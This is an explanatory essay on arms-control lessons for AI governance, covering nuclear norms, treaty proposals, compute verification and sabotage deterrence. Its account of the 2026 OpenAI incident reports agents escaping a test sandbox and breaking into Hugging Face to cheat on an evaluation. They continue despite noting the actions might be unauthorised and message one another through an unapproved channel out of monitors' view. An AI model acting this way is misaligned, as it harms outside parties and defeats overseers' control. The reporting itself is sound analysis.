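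A technology can also become easier or harder to inspect. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspections to tell the rockets from the missiles, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s Soviet military missiles were in underground silos while space rockets took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites, however, became harder to inspect. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, and three rounds of talks failed.

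The 1925 Geneva Protocol avoided the problem by restricting only the most visible act, using the weapons in battle. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments do the same for other hard-to-inspect technologies, managing behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. They acknowledge that with this approach, states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

### What a weapon is worth unused

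The table of invented values gave use and acquisition the same gain, which is unrealistic. Schelling observed that for sixty years states had successfully used nuclear weapons "for influence" and not on the battlefield. In his view, Soviet nuclear weapons had deterred NATO from intervening in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. A state that owns the bomb gets this benefit every day without breaking the norm against use. Firing the weapon would bring a further gain only in an emergency, and the state might lose much of what the weapon was protecting.

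In most years, the gain from using nuclear weapons is close to zero or negative, while the gain from having them is considerable. This difference is probably as important as detection in explaining why states have acquired nuclear weapons but not used them. But the gain from use could rise sharply for a government facing a disastrous defeat in war. In the example, that government would use nuclear weapons if G rose above 119, and inspectors would not have foreseen the rise.

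Schelling extended the argument to terrorists. A group would need many skilled people working in seclusion for months to build a bomb, and he hoped they would conclude that threatening to use it was worth more than exploding it. This argument seems much less reliable than the one about states. A group that wants mass death, or doubts that it can keep its bomb hidden, has little reason to delay using it.

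### Chemical attacks and nuclear abstainers

A chemical attack can be worthwhile for a government if the response is weak. Suppose the gain is 50, the chance of detection is 90%, the penalty from the response is 30 and the moral penalty is 10. The expected penalty is then 37, which is less than the gain, so the government attacks. Syria, protected by Russia's veto, was roughly in this position. In the Second World War, the main European enemies could all reply to gas with gas. The Geneva Protocol gave them a ready-made rule that each could keep as long as the other did, though Schelling says it does not by itself explain why they held back.

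Tear gas and chlorine have lawful uses, so the rule against chemical weapons is also less clear than "no gas", and governments again have to argue about which gases are allowed, where and for what purpose.

Biological weapons are a problem for any theory based mainly on detection. They have a lower p than chemical weapons, yet states have used them less. In terms of the condition, a lower G must have outweighed the lower p.

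Capable states that never built nuclear weapons present the opposite problem, because the table's values for weak detection imply that all of them should have cheated. Most had less to gain than the table assumes, often because an ally protected them. If G is 20 instead of 50, a government complies even when its chance of detection is only 20%. In Sweden, the domestic penalty for building a weapon was also unusually high. The norm against acquisition has therefore held best where governments were not strongly tempted, so reducing their reasons for wanting a weapon may do more than another round of inspections.

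This condition can explain too much, because G and M are hard to observe and anyone can account for any decision afterwards by choosing suitable values for them. It is more useful for p, the chance of detection, and S, the severity of the response, which outsiders can at least partly judge beforehand. Nuclear use is unusual because detection is nearly certain and the response could be catastrophic. Chemical use often doesn't bring a severe response, and biological use often goes undetected. Limits on use are therefore not always easier to keep, and the nuclear record shows only how such a limit fares when almost everything favours it.

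### Does the norm against use make possession more acceptable?

It seems odd that governments seek prestige from a weapon they consider too terrible to use. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* compares this to a society that abhors cannibalism but keeps making large cauldrons. It argues that both attitudes depend on the same clear line between nuclear and other weapons. An achievement brings prestige when everyone knows that everyone else recognises it, and this is easier if a country has either done it or not. Landing on the moon qualifies, but making a country somewhat more literate does not. Because a bomb is either nuclear or not, armies know where to stop and ambitious governments know what they have to acquire to gain prestige.

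If this is right, campaigns that emphasise how special nuclear weapons are may accidentally make them more attractive. The essay raises a similar worry that when powerful countries press North Korea or Iran to stop their nuclear programmes, the pressure increases the prestige of defying those powerful countries.

A firm norm against use could also make existing arsenals look harmless, which would help the nuclear powers put off disarmament. The evidence for this is weak, because those governments had other reasons to keep their weapons. In Sweden, disgust at nuclear weapons also worked against possession. The norm may even make the bomb less valuable, since a weapon is less frightening when nobody expects a government to fire it. But it will still frighten an enemy who threatens that government's survival, which is the threat that most worries states that want the bomb.

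The norm against use probably improves safety. The United States and the Soviet Union both spent heavily in the 1960s on conventional forces in Europe that would have been useless in a nuclear war. Schelling considered this an unacknowledged form of arms control, because it gave each side a way to fight without nuclear weapons. A government that does not expect a surprise attack can also wait before reacting to a warning. But two nuclear powers that trust the norm may take more risks in a conventional war. Schelling's main fear about India and Pakistan was that one of them might be tempted into a limited nuclear experiment in a military emergency, with no precedent for what would happen next.

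### What a norm against use cannot prevent

The condition describes a government that decides to break a limit. On 26 September 1983 the danger was that a government would retaliate for an attack that had not happened. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused Soviet warning satellites to register five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. Petrov could not have launched anything, and we do not know what his superiors would have done if he had told them the launches were real. Four years earlier, test data simulating a Soviet attack had got into the live American warning system and appeared on its screens as a real attack.

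The norm gives some protection here because it affects how people interpret a warning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a warning system always detects a real attack and produces a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, about 999 in every 1,000 alarms are false. If a severe crisis raises that chance to one in a hundred, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. Officers could then weigh the evidence correctly and still start a war over a false alarm, so the norm would give the least protection in a severe crisis, when they most needed it.

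Nuclear accidents can happen without any decision to attack. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. A government weapons engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. In January 1966 another bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over the area. Both bombers were on patrols meant to protect the American deterrent from a surprise attack, so the risk came from how the United States used its weapons for influence.

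Schelling said the United States did not learn until 1961 that nuclear warheads must be guarded exceptionally well against theft and unauthorised use as well as accidents. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Sharing such technology with new nuclear states would make their weapons safer but would also reward states that had broken the NPT. Schelling called this a dilemma and did not resolve it.

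Nobody is known to have stolen a complete nuclear weapon, but people have got near the material for one. In November 2007 armed men broke into Pelindaba, the South African site that stores highly enriched uranium from the country's dismantled bombs. They shot an employee and left without any uranium. The norm against use has little influence on people like this, just as the ban on biological weapons did not stop whoever posted the anthrax letters in 2001. Guards, locks and smaller stocks of material do more to stop them.

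The norm also doesn't stop a government from using a nuclear threat to get its way. It may depend on such threats, since fear of retaliation is part of S. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force others to give something up. They found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than others, perhaps because their targets doubted that they would use the weapons over such demands. But a threat can work without a formal demand. Russia has not fired a nuclear weapon in its war with Ukraine, but its arsenal has made Western governments more cautious about what they send to Ukraine and how they let Ukraine use it.

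## What would count as acquiring or using a dangerous AI system?

Rules on nuclear and biological weapons assume that people can say when a state has acquired a weapon and when it has used one, but neither moment is obvious with an AI system.

### From chips to harm

A company trains an AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. If they connect it to software tools so that it can carry out tasks by itself, people call it an agent.

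| Stage | Nearest counterpart in weapons | What an outsider can observe | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining chips | Building an enrichment plant | Sales records, large buildings and heavy electricity use, but not what the chips are for | Nobody directly |
| Training | Enriching uranium | Perhaps that a data centre is busy, but not how capable the model will be | Usually nobody, though agents can already act on other computers during training |
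| Holding the weights | Keeping a weapon in store | Almost nothing, since the weights fit on a few storage drives | Nobody, until someone steals or misuses a copy |
| Running the model inside the company | None that fits well | Little, unless the company reports it or a victim notices | The company, and anyone whose computers the agents can reach |
| Releasing it | Selling or giving away a weapon | The release itself, and what the model does when outsiders test it | Anyone its users target, or whom it harms by mistake |
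| Applying it to a harmful end | Use | Often the harm, but not always that AI was involved | The intended victims and bystanders |

Acquisition fits best at the third stage, because a thief who copies the weights has the model without training anything. Owning chips is closer to latency. Release could count as use if a company sells access to the model, which it can cut off, or as proliferation if it publishes the weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

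"Dangerous" is harder to define than the stages are. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a developer learns what a model can do mainly by running it, and may miss some abilities. A company could therefore acquire a dangerous system without knowing it, and discover the danger only once the system can already do harm.

### Agents that attacked outsiders during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, to decide what safeguards they needed. It meant to keep the agents running on these models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out, broke into parts of the company's own research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

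The agents attacked another company without being told to, because they were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but had wrongly concluded that the test required more, so the attack did not raise their scores. Some noted in their reasoning that their actions might be unauthorised, but continued.

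The agents obtained limited private data and login credentials from Hugging Face. They also got into an application that a customer was running on a third company's platform. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

Even the developer had trouble seeing what its model was doing. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert from OpenAI's monitoring led the company to its own agents. Agents had been leaving messages for one another through an unapproved channel since 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

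Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate analysis of how the agents had worked together. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The independent analysis therefore leaves out May and June, when the first warnings appeared, and the public depends largely on what OpenAI says about those months.

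If "use" means turning a weapon against someone, OpenAI did not use its model against Hugging Face. A norm against malicious use would not have prevented the attack, because nobody at OpenAI intended it. A norm against acquisition would have helped only if it had barred companies from building such a model or set conditions for testing it.

Nuclear weapons can also do harm without a decision to attack, as the bomber accidents of the 1960s showed. The difference is in how many chances there are for something to go wrong. A president might consider using nuclear weapons a few times in a term, and the norm can influence each decision. A company may start an agent hundreds of thousands of times without anyone considering an attack. Suppose that one run in 100,000 ends with an agent breaking into somebody else's system. The chance that this happens at least once in 100,000 runs is:

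1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

The formula treats the runs as independent, but in July they were not, because the agents shared what they found and one agent's success helped many others.

### How much like a laboratory accident?

The closest precedent is probably a laboratory leak, such as the one at Sverdlovsk. In both cases an institution was working with something dangerous, its barriers failed, and outsiders suffered although nobody had decided to attack them. OpenAI also had a protective reason for its tests, much as biodefence laboratories do for studying germs. The Soviet government blamed bad meat for 13 years, whereas OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement the day after it traced the attack to its agents.

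But microbes escape because a filter breaks or a worker is careless, not because they search for a gap. When OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that its agents had exploited, the agents found another way onto the internet the same day. A barrier that prevents accidents may not stop an agent that keeps trying. OpenAI's training may also have made the problem worse, which laboratories don't usually have to worry about with microbes. The company found that agents had increasingly tried to cheat during one training run, and that the training had then reinforced this behaviour.

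In other ways the AI incident was easier to deal with. Escaped microbes can multiply in the people they infect, whereas these agents depended on a model that OpenAI controlled, so the company could stop the tests and lock away the weights. OpenAI would lose that control if an agent copied the weights to computers elsewhere. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, so the harm was also much smaller than at Sverdlovsk, where the leak killed at least 66 people.

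### The case for and against the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of the similarities are real. The leading AI developers and their governments fear falling behind, as the nuclear powers did. In a model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz describes, the danger is greatest when rivals are closely matched, and spending on safety can increase risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

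AI also resembles nuclear weapons in being hard to keep secret. Toby Ord, one of the researchers in the review, notes that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concludes that an AI developer with equally good security would still have rivals close behind, so it could not count on time for safety research just before the most powerful systems arrive.

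Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) notes that the American effort to share peaceful nuclear technology in the 1950s probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, though it also produced many of today's controls. Many proposals for governing AI treat chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium because few companies can make the most advanced ones.

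Critics of the non-proliferation model reply that the most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. Sweden could give up the bomb and keep its power stations, but a country that gave up advanced AI might lose growth and medical research as well as military power. In the condition G < pS + M, the gain from acquisition, G, is therefore high for almost everyone, including governments with no enemies.

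Private companies also do much of the work of developing AI. The NPT could bind governments because governments owned all the nuclear weapons, but a company made the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack.

An AI model is also far cheaper to copy than a nuclear bomb, since a second bomb needs as much uranium as the first and copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. A. Q. Khan's customers still had to build centrifuges after they bought his designs, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

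There is also no agreed threshold for what makes an AI system dangerous. Physics determines roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can keep the same threshold for years. The natural equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a dangerous model that takes 100 units to train today would take 12.5 in three years, and a limit set at 100 would no longer cover it.

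AI has had no event like Hiroshima either. Zaidi and Dafoe think governments seriously discussed international control of nuclear technology after 1945 because of the bomb's spectacular impact and the sense of crisis. The main proposal, the American Baruch Plan, still failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", but the attack killed nobody and did not show the public clearly what a rule should forbid.

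Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because we learn something by finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is true, but the same reasoning would justify comparing AI with almost anything.

Vermeer's answer is more useful because it depends on the kind of AI. He compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. A nuclear-style system of control might suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes large resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical equipment that others can monitor. He thinks genetic engineering is a better guide for dangerous AI that is easy to obtain, and the internet for low-risk AI. The best comparison for a model might be nuclear technology while only a few companies can build it, then genetic engineering once somebody publishes its weights.

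AI resembles biological weapons more than nuclear weapons in how easily it can be copied and how readily it can serve either peaceful or harmful purposes. A stock of microbes can grow from a tiny sample, and the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. But a model can't run without chips and electricity, so AI has a physical bottleneck that biology mostly lacks. The Biological Weapons Convention was also easy to agree on because many governments saw little value in germ weapons, and few think that about AI. A ban on acquiring advanced AI would therefore face the kind of demand that makes nuclear weapons hard to limit, and much of the difficulty of verifying compliance with a ban on biological weapons.

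### Would a machine adviser share the nuclear taboo?

AI could also affect the older norms, because armed forces have begun to use language models for analysis and advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne of King's College London says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he expects models to increasingly shape what human strategists discuss.

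Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model announced a planned action and then privately chose its actual one, which could be different. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

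Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. Both sides also made nuclear signals in 95% of them, which is the figure in King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the nuclear threshold every time and won 75% of them.

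The 95% figure may be somewhat too high. Payne counts any move above a certain point on his ladder as tactical use, but threats of a strategic strike are also above that point, so some of the games he counted may have involved only threats.

He suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or that the human record may be too short to show how leaders behave under enough pressure, in which case the models' behavior is evidence about our own. The Cold War war games that Pauly studied count somewhat against the second explanation, since the human players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even though nobody would have died.

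A simpler experiment tests the taboo more directly, because the opponent cannot retaliate. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single move in a fictional board game and told them their leaders expected to win. In one version, the model's side was already certain to win without a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 still launched in every English-language run, and five other models launched in more than half of theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs but in no Japanese runs.

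Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude to reason in Japanese. Launches fell from 93% to 37%. In Japanese, the model often mentioned moral cost or the loss of millions of lives, although the prompt had not. Touchent could not inspect the models' training data but suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear war, which emphasizes the victims, has influenced them. If so, a model may learn part of the taboo from what people have written and apply it only in some languages.

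*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far more restraint. It asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios, repeated every prompt five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. All three studies included GPT-5.2, so comparing that model's results across them shows how much the set-up matters.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
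|---|---|---|
| Payne | Win a crisis lasting up to 40 turns against another model | Crossed the threshold for tactical use in 64% of its games |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a board game against an opponent who could not retaliate | 93–100% of runs, depending on the situation and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five courses of action to a nuclear-armed state | Under 2% of answers about escalation |

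The percentages are not strictly comparable, since one is a share of games and the others are shares of single answers. Still, a model that launches almost every time in one test and almost never in another doesn't have a taboo in the human sense, because a taboo is supposed to hold no matter how much there is to gain by breaking it.

The models in Jensen and colleagues' study chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use much less often. All five repetitions gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options. On whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, the models advised against it at least 99% of the time, which is more consistent than real governments have been. But the study has no human answers for comparison, and multiple-choice questions leave out much of what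 an adviser could suggest.

Other researchers doubt that the models themselves cause the escalation. In the wargame in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players twice avoided war. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers gave one side the explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran only a few games and also let the players write their own moves, so they cannot tell which difference from Payne's study mattered. The table is consistent with their suspicion about goals, since GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use most often in the two studies where it was trying to win.

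Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' failure to de-escalate on their training texts. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about backing down, and governments exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons. They also object that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. Payne's results are therefore a poor basis for predicting what human leaders would do, but they are still relevant to deciding whether to use a model as an adviser.

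Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A president who follows a model's advice would still face the public outrage that worried Nixon. But the taboo has also discouraged officials from even studying nuclear options, before any decision to use them, as General Westmoreland found in 1968. A model that readily lists a nuclear threat among its options would weaken this restraint. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation. A machine's recommendation might sway officials as the opinion poll did in Smetana and colleagues' experiment, but Jensen and colleagues leave the effect of such advice on human decisions to future research.

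## Should AI agreements limit development, spread or use?

An agreement on AI could restrict what people do with a model, who can obtain one, or which models companies may build. Some strategists would rather threaten sabotage, which needs no agreement. Governments have tried a version of each approach with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

### Rules on use

Rules on use require the least sacrifice. A government that promises never to let a machine decide to launch its nuclear weapons gives up no economic growth or medical research, and few leaders want to hand over that decision anyway. The rule is also simple, and Schelling thought rivals could recognise simple limits without much negotiation. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

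Xi and President Trump went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These rules differ, since a drone that picks its own target would break the first but perhaps not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

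Governments can also ban particular applications. A 1995 protocol forbids the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the European Union has banned AI systems for social scoring since February 2025.

Iraq and Syria broke a fairly clear rule against using chemical weapons when they expected little punishment, even though other governments could see the victims. With AI, outsiders may not even see the violation, because an officer who weighs a machine's advice looks the same as one who approves it in five seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

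Supporters can answer that governments could turn the promise into procedures, such as a minimum review time or a check by a second officer who has not seen the machine's advice, and then invite each other to watch exercises. That would make a rule on nuclear launch well worth having, but the rule would not prevent an accident like OpenAI's in July.

### Limits on spread

Every additional holder of a dangerous model adds another chance of theft, accident or deliberate attack. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have also worked better than Kennedy and most forecasters expected. The United States uses the bottleneck in advanced chips to slow China's AI development, although it has licensed some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors.

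Model weights need a different kind of protection, because a thief can copy them. One method, which Anthropic said in May 2025 it had begun to use, is to limit how fast data can leave the data centre. A thief could send out one terabyte of weights in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, the theft would take three months, and somebody would probably notice. But a company that sells access to its model has to send out the model's answers, so it can't set the limit as low as it would like. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

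A. Q. Khan got centrifuge parts past export controls by splitting his orders among many firms, and chips are easier to ship than centrifuges. Controls also work best on countries that are far behind, but Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the best American models are only about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

Publishing a model's weights ends this kind of control for that model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI published those of gpt-oss-120b that August. Users can retrain such models to remove the safeguards. People who favour open weights reply that outsiders can study such models, and that a handful of companies should not control such an important technology. Both are good reasons to publish a harmless model, but they are much weaker if the model could help someone kill many people.

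The main reply to all these objections is that even a temporary delay is useful. Chip controls also limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief can run at once, which matters if the harm comes from thousands of agents working together. But limits on spread leave the most capable models with the companies that already have them, including the one whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Limits on development

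The most detailed proposal to limit development is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

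They argue that governments have to act before anyone trains such a model. Once it exists, governments would have to control every computer able to run it, which would be far more intrusive than controlling a few large training runs. Nobody can predict how much training makes a model that dangerous, so a limit on training needs a wide safety margin. It would also not be enough for one country to stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States did so, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

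The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. It bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring and may use only methods on an approved list, while smaller runs are unrestricted. Existing models stay legal, but further training may not exceed 10^23 operations. By the authors' estimate, training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the draft would forbid training a new model with as much computation as one that anyone can already download.

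The draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Its limits on training apply regardless of purpose, unlike the BWC's ban. Anyone who exceeds them without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. In an emergency, a technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Members would deny AI chips to countries that didn't join. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means.

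The Soviet Union violated the BWC from the start, and advanced AI would probably tempt governments to cheat far more than germ weapons did. The council would also approve challenge inspections, and it could act only by consensus, so the draft seems to let China or the United States block an inspection of itself, much as Russia's veto protected Syria.

Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, so each could still gather evidence if the other blocked an inspection. More fundamentally, they argue that superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain by cheating, but a leader who thought his own engineers could control the system would have an enormous reason to cheat. The treaty therefore depends less on inspectors than on whether leaders accept this view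 of the danger, and experts disagree about it. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and argue that even this would justify a halt.

They concede that no government has the political will for the treaty today, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency measures. They also admit that it would mean giving up some of the benefits of AI and the American lead, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. They think having no treaty would be worse, because between one and ten people might then control a superintelligence.

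### Can anyone check what the chips are doing?

Scher and colleagues would combine several methods, since each has gaps.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, starting at the factory | Who owns each new chip and where it should be | Chips sold before the register began, and smuggled ones |
| Electricity records and satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites, and what any site is computing |
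| Inspectors or tamper-resistant devices inside data centres | Whether chips are training a model or running one | What the finished model can do |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Projects whose staff are few, loyal or afraid |

Compute resembles nuclear material in some ways. The largest training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. So few companies make these chips that a register could cover nearly all new production. But chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. North Korea's plutonium work left traces that inspectors could sample later, whereas a training run leaves only files, which the owner can hide, delete or forge. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous access to the chips until engineers can build reliable monitoring devices into them.

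The draft lets anyone keep 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Each can perform up to 989 × 10^12 operations a second. If they run at half that speed, the time they need to reach the banned level is:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 126 million seconds, or about four years

That is slow enough to discourage most people. But the same chips would take about two weeks to pass the 10^22 level, where monitoring is supposed to begin.

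Limits on chips become less effective every year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in two weeks. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, but research is much harder to inspect because a new algorithm can start as an idea in somebody's notebook.

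A government that wanted to cheat could also divide a training run among many small sites. A hundred groups of 16 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about two weeks if they lost no time exchanging data, and the chips would cost around $50 million. Slow connections between the sites would make the run take longer, perhaps much longer. Under the draft, chips that work together count as one cluster even if they are in different places, but inspectors would still have to find them.

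Open weights let people skip the most expensive part of training, which the publisher has already done. The limit of 10^23 operations on further training is meant for models that already exist, but 16 unmonitored chips could reach it in about five months.

Whistleblowers could help most in exposing banned research, which only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 500 staff, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 92%, but with 50 it is only 22%. Even the lower figure may be too high for a police state, as Biopreparat's long secrecy suggests. If AI agents take over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer staff, so fewer people could report them.

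Compute for the largest training runs is still more like nuclear material than biology, in that it is relatively easy to track and restrict. The research that improves training is already more like biology, and each improvement also makes compute harder to control, because training a given model then takes fewer chips. A treaty based on counting chips would probably work better in its first few years than later.

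### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed relying on deterrence instead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and cyberattacks on the training run, and bomb the data centres if that failed. Each state would expect this and so would not try to build such an AI. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

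Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects is attractive because it doesn't require trust, inspectors or agreement about what a safe model is. The largest data centres are also hard to hide and easy to damage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state facing domination by a rival would consider sabotage anyway, so governments should make the threat clear in advance to avoid an unintended war.

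Attacks on nuclear sites have a mixed record. Iraq hid and enlarged its programme after Israel bombed Osirak, and the strikes on Iran in 2025 ended most inspections. A state that expected sabotage would have similar reasons to move its chips underground or spread them among many sites. It could also keep copies of the model's weights elsewhere, so the model might survive even if an attack destroyed the chips. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States bombed them. An American president might hesitate to bomb data centres in China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

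Deterrence by sabotage also requires states to decide when to act. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an explosion that everyone can see, whereas a state threatening sabotage would have to judge from outside whether a rival's model was about to become too powerful. If it attacked too early, it would punish a state that had kept within the limits, and other states would have less reason to restrain themselves.

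Supporters can reply that sabotage does not have to be violent or permanent. Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program only briefly, but it did not start a war, and even a few months' delay could matter a lot in a close AI race. This is a reasonable case for covert sabotage as a last resort, and Scher and colleagues also allow for disrupting a project that breaks their treaty. The case for sabotage as a substitute for a treaty is much weaker, because states would have no agreed limit to stay within.

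Deterrence also assumes that whoever builds the system will control it. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems less sure. In an essay of 22 November 2026, which VOA quotes, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

### When should the limits end?

Most proposals to limit AI treat the limits as temporary, because a permanent ban would prevent AI's benefits as well as its risks. Finke supposes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computing used in training, and asks how they should decide when to lift the cap. Existing treaties offer little guidance, since none of those Finke surveyed, including the NPT and the BWC, lists the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly set out how a single state may leave.

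A good condition should track the real danger, even when companies try hard to meet it without reducing that danger. It should also leave governments some freedom, be easy to check and have worked before. Finke ranks these aims in that order, but they conflict. An expiry date is very easy to check, but the danger may not have passed by then, and companies could spend the final year preparing for a burst of training. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might reject its verdict because they worry about different risks, such as unemployment rather than rogue AI.

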